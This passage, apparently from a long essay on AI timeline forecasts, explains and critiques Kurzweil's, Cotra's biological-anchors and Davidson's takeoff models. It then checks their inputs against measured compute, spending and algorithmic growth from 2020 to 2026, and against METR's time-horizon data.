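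Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a similar comparison with a much higher endpoint. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second.
3. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore perform at least 10^26 calculations a second, as many as all human brains.
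4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second. The same budget will then add 10^35 a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The factor of a billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. Kurzweil rejected the early 2030s as the date of the singularity because he thought intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. If he had chosen equality with human brains as his endpoint, the same calculation would have given a date more than ten years earlier.

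Between the second step and the fourth, computing power per dollar rises a billionfold in about 14 years, doubling every five or six months. Kurzweil expects doubling times to keep shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at one year, the date would move to the early 2060s.

He agreed that someone would have to work out the software as well as build fast hardware. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of this progress with that of hardware, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time.

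### Cotra's estimate of the computation needed

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the study of the brain in Moravec's forecast with the training of neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them by trial and error on huge amounts of data. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program, which is why a machine as fast as a brain was not enough to make Moravec's forecast come true.

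Cotra's 2020 report estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Cotra's calculation starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The middle of that range comes from the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which each pass on about one signal a second. Carlsmith counted each signal as roughly one FLOP. After comparing natural systems with artificial ones, Cotra judged that AI would probably be ten times less efficient than the brain. She therefore estimated that a transformative model would run at about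 10^16 FLOP a second.

Nothing in biology corresponds exactly to training a neural network, so Cotra used six guesses at the training computation, each based on quantities from biology. These guesses are called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed to train a transformative model from the amount a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP a second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, slightly more than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because developers had already used nearly this much computation without producing anything transformative. Her adjusted median for this anchor is 10^28 FLOP.

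The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying this by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP a second for each gives 10^41 FLOP. The figure per animal is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because such creatures vastly outnumber animals with larger brains.

Three more anchors ask how much training a neural network would need if it ran at the speed Cotra had chosen. Such a network would have about 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Measurements on smaller networks show how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters. For a network of this size, they imply about 10^14 training examples. The remaining unknown is H, the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A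 player of a slot machine knows the result in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra measured H in "subjective seconds". In one subjective second, a model takes in as much data as a person does in a second, or three to four words for a model that reads text. The training computation is then

10^16 FLOP per subjective second × H × 10^14 examples = H × 10^30 FLOP

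Cotra had no good way to estimate the horizon length, H, and called it her largest source of uncertainty. She divided the possible values into short (up to about 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years).

The last anchor uses the genome, which contains instructions for growing a brain. Evolution searched among genomes rather than designing brains directly. If researchers could search in a similar way, their model might need only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Each test would take a long time, though, because a brain has to develop before anyone can judge its genome. Cotra's median estimate for this anchor is 10^33 FLOP.

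| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| All six are much too low | Higher still | 10% |

Alexander entered these weights in Cotra's spreadsheet. Epoch AI has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, which would make the date slightly later.

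Each anchor has its own wide range, and the weighted combination has a median of about 10^35 FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

### Cheaper hardware, more spending and better algorithms

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP would have cost a billion billion dollars, more than the world economy produces in ten thousand years. Cotra expected three trends to make the computation affordable.

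She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. The price had recently halved only every three or four years, but she thought the older, faster trend would return. She expected chips designed for AI to help at first, and perhaps technologies such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current, to help later. She considered these forecasts the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not consulted any hardware experts.

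For spending, Cotra started with a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. She reasoned that the leading technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values about ten times as high, which they could borrow against. She therefore thought that by 2040 one of them might spend several hundred billion dollars on a transformative model, including about $100 billion on the final training run. That requires spending on a run to double every two years or slightly more slowly. She capped spending on a run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and assumed that this economy would grow by 3% a year.

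Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace, with a halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She argued that researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as image recognition, but that nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

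A rough calculation shows how the trends combine. It assumes that spending doubles every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years, and it uses American output to set the cap on spending. The last row is effective compute, the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^20 |
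| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | About $500 billion |
| FLOP in that run | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3 times | 1,000 times |
| Effective compute | 10^27 | 2 × 10^35 |

Effective compute passes the median requirement of 10^35 FLOP in about 2049. Cotra's full calculation repeats this for the whole range of requirements, which gives a 10% chance of affordable training by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 for her own forecast.

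Until spending reaches its cap in the 2040s, the three trends together raise effective compute tenfold about every three years. If the estimated requirement is ten times too low, the date is about three years too early. A thousandfold change, the difference between one horizon and the next, moves the date by about nine years. This is why very different anchors can still give dates within a few decades of each other. Once spending hits the cap, a tenfold increase takes more than four years, so the same error in the requirement moves the date further.

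### How far other inputs move the median

Cotra described a range of views that she thought someone could reasonably hold. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects her figures:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The median can move forty years later but only ten years earlier. These are her judgments about plausible opinions, not a statistical confidence interval.

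Alexander reran the model with his own inputs. He changed the weights, cut the spending cap to a tenth of Cotra's, lowered economic growth to 2% a year, and assumed that hardware prices would halve every 3.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But they partly cancelled out, since faster algorithms more than made up for slower hardware. The median would have moved further if all the changes had pushed it in the same direction.

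Inputs from other forecasters in 2022 moved the median much further, although not every input made it later. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each of the three questions relevant to Cotra's trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into the model and left the anchors unchanged.

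| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median | 2050 | About 2090 |

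Growth in spending accounts for more of the forty-year difference than any other input. Many superforecasters took current costs and added a modest increase, while Cotra worked backwards from what a rich company could raise. Some of the questions also differed. For instance, the superforecasters estimated retail chip prices, not the discounted prices large companies pay, and they forecast improvements in algorithms only for image recognition.

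The superforecasters didn't believe the result either. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked them directly, their median answer was under 4%. Part of this gap comes from the direct question's stricter definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. The rest suggests that they doubted the model's structure or its anchors, neither of which the tournament had asked about.

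### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's model sets the speed of its trends in advance, regardless of how capable AI becomes. In January 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI contributes to its own development. It forecasts when AI will be able to do every cognitive task that people are paid to do. It also forecasts the length of the "takeoff", which is the time AI takes to get there from being able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value.

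Davidson's best guess is that doing all the tasks requires a model trained with 10^36 FLOP, a little above Cotra's median. He puts the requirement for 20% of the tasks about 10,000 times lower, but allows for anything from a tenfold to a billionfold gap. Two feedback loops then speed up progress. AI that can do a small share of the tasks attracts much more investment, and AI that can do research improves both algorithms and chips.

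Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten includes Davidson's rough illustration of the second loop. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all the tasks, the easy discoveries will be gone and a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A training run of 10^32 FLOP spread over four months needs hardware that performs about 10^25 FLOP a second. A tenth of that hardware could run 100 million AI researchers that need 10^16 FLOP a second each. They could complete a doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

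That assumes the AI researchers never have to wait for anything. In practice they would need new chips, long training runs and, at first, people to do whatever AI couldn't. Davidson represents such bottlenecks with a formula from economics. If M is the work done by machines and L the work done by people, output is

(w·M^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Apart from the weight w, this is the formula Hanson used to combine two sectors. The constant ρ determines how easily one kind of work replaces the other, and Davidson chose −0.5, based on comparable cases in economics. With equal weights and one unit of each kind of work, output is 1. Even unlimited machine work then raises output only to 4, because the work that people still do limits it. As AI learns to do more tasks, this limit rises, and progress can accelerate sharply near the end of the process.

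Davidson simulated many possible worlds, drawing values for 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones. In the typical result, AI can do all the tasks by 2043, about nine years before Cotra's median. Extra investment and automated research account for the difference. AI takes about three years to go from 20% of the tasks to all of them, and Davidson guesses that AI far beyond human ability would follow within another year. The 2043 date is for what AI could do in principle. Companies would still have to adapt it to particular jobs and build robots for physical work.

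Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer looks reasonable, and noted that 2043 was close to what many people in the field expected at the time. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because the field had no common view for it to match. In his experiments with the model, most changes moved the date without removing the late acceleration. To remove it, he had to assume severe bottlenecks, make extra researchers nearly useless, or switch to Davidson's conservative settings.

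The dates also depend on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Davidson's code calculates the requirements for easy tasks from two numbers, the requirement for all the tasks and its ratio to the requirement for 20% of them. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson thought, but leaves the figure for 20% alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Davidson's best guess | With harder final tasks |
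|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP | 10^39 FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |
| 20% | 10^32 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |

The easiest tasks now need less than a tenth as much computation, so AI reaches 6% of the tasks, the level at which investment surges in the model, about two and a half years sooner. This change is unjustified, because evidence that the last tasks are harder is no reason to think the first ones are easier.

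The same assumption affects how far the final date moves if a single discovery closes the gap between 20% and 100%. The date comes forward by a little over a year in Davidson's version, and by 3.4 years if the easy tasks keep their original requirements. Errors of a few years don't undermine the case for an acceleration, but they are as long as the takeoff the model predicts.

### Whether brains reveal what AI needs

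Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field of AI alignment research and expected AI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that brains and AI systems probably use computation just as differently, and that the comparison looks informative only to people who don't know how either one uses it. In his view, adding a training step to Moravec's argument doesn't repair it.

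Alexander illustrates a related worry with an imaginary Victorian who expects spaceships to be as large as the Moon, since the Moon is the one large object known to travel through space. Ships were doubling in length about every 18 years, so this method also gives a date of 2052. The trend was real, but a ship's length has little to do with reaching space.

Cotra's approach partly answers this objection, because computation can make up for ignorance. A developer who knows very little can search through more possibilities, in the extreme case by repeating evolution. Making a ship longer, by contrast, will never get it into orbit. Knowing more reduces the computation needed for the search, and the trend in algorithms measures that reduction. The anchors also cover 13 orders of magnitude, so Cotra was not claiming to know the requirement precisely.

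Yudkowsky replied that important advances do more than make old methods more efficient. Cotra's trend implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, so researchers should be able to reproduce any result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation. He thought this was plainly false. The researcher Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, offered evidence from chess. A team with a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. If it had run the old program on modern hardware, it could have spent less than a thousandth of the money. Hardware therefore looks more important when the goal is to match an old result for less money. But Christiano agreed that the old programs could hardly reach modern strength on any amount of hardware.

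Cotra's forecast depends on the second kind of comparison, because her requirement is the computation that 2020 algorithms would need to reach a level no one had reached. If they could not reach it with any amount of computation, the requirement has no definite value, and a steady halving time can't describe the discovery that makes reaching it possible. Mark Xu, another participant in the debate, suggested that the trend could still hold because every algorithm works well up to some amount of computation, and researchers usually find a better one soon after they have enough hardware to use it. Carl Shulman similarly argued that hardware had grown far more than the number of researchers and had prompted many of the new ideas, so forecasts should give it the most attention. Their account fits the history of neural networks, which became competitive decades after their invention, once researchers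 had enough computing power, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the next algorithm as soon as the trend requires.

Even if Yudkowsky's criticism of the method is right, it doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late. Moravec's forecast was too early, and a new approach might need more computation than current ones, just as training did. Yudkowsky still expected the model's date to be too late. He thought the computation required was between that of a childhood and that of all of evolution, and that new ideas would bring it closer to that of a childhood.

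He also found the date suspicious because it fit "Platt's law", the claim, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years after her report. The researcher Matthew Barnett tested the law on past forecasts compiled by AI Impacts. A straight line through all of them didn't support it well, but the fit improved when he left out every date after 2100, a cut he called arbitrary. The median wait was then 25 years. The pattern is a reason to suspect that expectations influence the choice of inputs, but it can't show that any particular input is wrong.

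Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. If training a very large network is an unusually wasteful way to build AI, the year when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and better ideas could only make AI arrive sooner. This claim is more modest than a median of 2052, and Yudkowsky's argument about energy weakens it less. It still assumes that such a network would work and that nothing else, such as regulation or a lack of suitable data, would delay it.

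### Dependence on continued hardware progress

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model mostly restated Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing power. If that trend continues long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any requirement, however absurd the anchor behind it. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth. If hardware keeps improving, the model must still estimate when there will be enough of it.

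In the rough calculation above, effective compute grows by a little over eight orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2050, of which cheaper hardware contributes three. If hardware prices stopped falling in 2025 and the other trends continued, the median requirement would become affordable in about 2074, not 2049. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the date depends heavily on hardware, but better algorithms and more spending contribute most of the growth. The comparison to a meteor collision is also poor, because a slowdown in chip progress is far more likely, and several of the superforecasters expected such a slowdown.

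Nostalgebraist also briefly noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. Cotra had based it mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model.

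## The biological anchors forecast checked against 2020 to 2026

Cotra's median date for transformative AI is still about 25 years away, so nobody can check it yet. But six years of data now exist on the growth rates behind it: those of developers' spending, the cost of computation, the length of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. In 2025 John Crox put measurements from the research group Epoch AI into Davidson's model, and in February 2026 Alexander used Crox's work for a retrospective in Astral Codex Ten. These comparisons test only the forecast's inputs.

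### The inputs compared with measurements

The figures below are yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. The first two columns convert Cotra's doubling times and Davidson's default settings into the same form.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
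| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Rising |
| Computation in the largest run | 1.7 to 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6 to 4.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 14 |

Cotra did fairly well on spending up to 2025. She expected the largest training run to cost about $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million in 2020, GPT-4 about $50 million in 2022 and GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, about $400 million. Her figures were too high, but real costs rose faster than she expected and closed much of the gap. The table makes her forecast look somewhat worse than it was, because it compares the slower growth she expected after 2025 with measurements from earlier years.

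The superforecasters whose answers moved the model's median to about 2090 did worse. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, less than GPT-4 had already cost in 2022. Hadshar also found that they underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy.

Cotra's original report also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Her 2020 figures imply about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18. The newest chip was two to three times better than the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Her growth rate for hardware was close to the measured one, but her starting level was too low. In her model, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about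 three years.

Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs. A developer who trains for six months instead of three gets twice the computation from the same chips. Spending growth of 2.6 times a year and hardware improvement of 1.35 times a year combine to give growth of 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.6, and longer runs may explain part of the difference. Runs can't keep getting longer, because one that took several years would finish with outdated chips and methods.

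The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become roughly 20% to 40% more efficient each year. The measured rate is about 200%, which halves the computation needed for a given result every seven or eight months.

### How much growth the forecasts assumed

Crox and Alexander report different figures for the yearly growth of effective compute in the original forecasts. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model, while Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson both expected 3.6.

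The inputs support Crox. In Davidson's default settings, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips by 19%, and the share of those chips used to train AI by about 55%. Research effort on algorithms grows by about 19%, including population growth, and each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. That gives:

computation: 1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 = 1.90

algorithms: 1.19^1.25 = 1.24

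effective compute: 1.90 × 1.24 = 2.36

Slow improvement in chips brings the total growth in effective compute to about 2.5 times a year. Cotra's inputs give nearly the same rate. If spending doubles every two years, hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.30 = 2.4 times a year.

Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in raw computation, before any gain from algorithms, so he may have taken the number from the wrong column. The figure roughly matches Cotra's forecast, but only for 2020 to 2025, when she expected spending to rise about 2.2-fold a year, which would have raised effective compute about 3.7-fold a year. Her date depends mostly on growth after 2025.

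A simplified calculation shows how much the rate matters. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Cotra's median requirement was 10^35, which is twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

With growth of 2.5 times a year, the wait from 2020 is 30 years, which gives 2050, very close to Cotra's median. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the wait is just under 12 years, which gives 2032 after rounding. Constant growth of 3.6 times a year would have given about 2042, which is another sign that Cotra didn't assume that rate.

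The same formula gives a date for each of her anchors:

| Anchor | Median requirement | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 10^28 FLOP | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 2055 | 2034 |
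| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 2065 | 2037 |

Faster growth makes all the dates earlier and brings them closer together. The anchors' dates span 32 years in the slower-growth column and 12 in the faster-growth column, so the choice of anchor matters much less than it seemed to in 2020. The lifetime anchor is the only one whose date under faster growth has passed. By this calculation, effective compute is now around 10^30, a hundred times that anchor's median, but transformative AI has not arrived. Cotra had given the anchor a weight of only 5%.

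The later dates in the last column are probably too early. If the cost of a training run started at $400 million and grew by a factor of 2.6 every year, it would pass 1% of American output, Cotra's cap on spending, in about seven years. Spending growth would have to slow by then, so each remaining factor of ten in compute would take longer to reach.

### How an easy image task misled the forecast

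Hernandez and Brown, whose study was Cotra's main evidence on algorithms, retrained six image-recognition systems published between 2012 and 2019. Each had to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019 this target was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in the computation needed to reach it. Researchers were then working on accuracy that AlexNet could not reach, where more gains remained.

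According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Even within image recognition, a 2022 Epoch AI analysis found that the computation needed was halving every nine months, compared with every sixteen months in Hernandez and Brown's estimate.

Cotra then lowered her assumed rate of improvement further, from the 1.68 times a year implied by Hernandez and Brown's result to about 1.3, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The actual rate was about 3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of the error comes from her adjustment and the rest comes from Hernandez and Brown's estimate.

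She also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, which had halved its running time every 13 months over two decades, and an older survey of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. A forecaster who used all these figures unadjusted would still have expected slower progress than occurred.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study written at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, describes her three trends as logistic curves, with algorithmic gains capped at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Improving threefold each year for six years gives a total gain of a factor of about 730, well above the lowest cap, a factor of 10.

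The measured rate is not very precise either. Epoch AI had few data points, and the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from that of better training data. Some methods also help only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs worse than older designs in small models but better in large ones. The gain therefore depends on model size, and effective compute can't fully represent this because it treats algorithms as a simple multiplier.

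### Why the range of dates was too narrow

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of affordable training by 2031, as Astral Codex Ten reported at the time. Many forecasters now put the arrival of human-level AI around then. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her range looked wide because her estimates of the computation needed covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. But she used single growth paths for hardware prices and algorithms. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, objected that this made the model overconfident.

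The simplified calculation shows why he was right. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, it rises by less than five orders of magnitude in 12 years. Training could then be affordable by 2032 only if it required less than 10^28 FLOP, about the median of the lifetime anchor. If the requirement is instead fixed at 10^35 FLOP and yearly growth varies between 2 and 10 times, the date ranges from 2032 to 2060. Cotra had described her work on algorithms as the least thorough part of the model, so she could easily have justified a wide range for that input.

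### How Crox got a date of about 2030

Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but only one of the two changes Crox made to the model came from Epoch AI's measurements of growth. Crox started from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, which give about 2040, rather than from Davidson's published median of 2043.

| Version of Davidson's model | AI can do all the tasks |
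|---|---|
| Default settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios | 2030 |

The second change lowers the computation needed to automate every task from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. Crox judged that the models of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research work and estimated that training them took about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's curve then gives the compute needed for 100%. Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to base on evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

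Crox estimates that the measured growth rates account for about half of the move from 2040 to 2030. The other half depends on a judgment about what models could do in 2024 and on Davidson's untested curve.

Crox's most aggressive scenario has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. His central scenario reaches that point in 2027 or 2028, with AI research barely speeding up before then. Research may already be speeding up more than that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI helps research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

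In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that the findings substantially shortened his expected timeline. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. He argued that a doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments is not yet cancelling the benefit of extra AI researchers, but that the shortage could still appear later.

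### Who deserves the credit

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound. As she had assumed, more computation drove most of the progress since 2020, and researchers could measure better algorithms as a multiplier on that computation. He thinks one bad input made her date wrong, and that correcting it would have brought the forecast close to what many experts now expect.

The claim about one input is only partly right. In the simplified calculation, correcting only the estimate for algorithms raises yearly growth from 2.4 to 5.6 times and gives 2036. Correcting only the growth of raw computation gives 2038, and correcting both gives 2032. Alexander's figure of 3.6 makes the original forecast of raw computation look better than it was, so the error in algorithms seems to be nearly the whole problem.

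Critics object more to the requirement of 10^35 FLOP, which they argue was a guess that mattered more than any of the growth rates. Keeping all of Cotra's trends but assuming a much lower requirement could have given a date near 2030 from the start. Averaging several guesses helps only if each one has some connection to the right answer, and the critics doubt that the computation done by nematodes has any. Alexander's reply that the extreme anchors cancel out shows that the average is insensitive to them, but not that the middle is correct.

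Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed a more specific objection from David Schneider-Joseph. To estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared natural systems with artificial ones, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Almost none of these comparisons involve the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model adds algorithmic progress only from 2020 onwards. If the estimate actually described the algorithms of 2010, threefold improvement each year for ten years would make the computing requirement for 2020 almost 60,000 times lower. This objection seems stronger than the one about nematodes, because it affects the anchors Cotra weighted most heavily.

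The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new approach to invalidate the calculation. Since 2024, "reasoning" models have improved partly by doing more computation when answering a question, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Critics see this shift as the kind of change he expected. Alexander considers it too small to count, given the twelve orders of magnitude in the forecast. The disagreement is hard to settle because anyone can describe a new method afterwards as a gain in effective compute.

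Both sides judge the forecast against what experts expect in 2026, and those expectations could be wrong too. Yudkowsky offered even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, and that date is also still in the future.

### Time horizons as a more direct measure

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. METR measures what comes out, by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

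p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, p is at least 80% only when t is a quarter of h or less.

METR's horizon is the length of task a model can do, measured by how long the task takes people, while the horizon H in Cotra's formula is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved a model. Alexander treats the two as similar and concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, since models can already do tasks that take people hours. That doesn't follow, because the anchor requires 10^32 FLOP, which no developer has reached. If anything, the evidence favors a short H, because developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, which gives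 feedback almost immediately.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the fitted trend, but the two measurements used different tasks. METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026).

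In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She now works at METR and has also forecast this measure. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this prediction was much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to her January prediction. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for such a large revision.

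The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large would move a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

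It is less clear how well the measure represents ordinary work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is a matter of judgment.

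*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag its performance on the tests by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so the delay would grow if that continued. Four months of data are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon could do three days of any employee's work.

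### Forecasts that assume faster doublings

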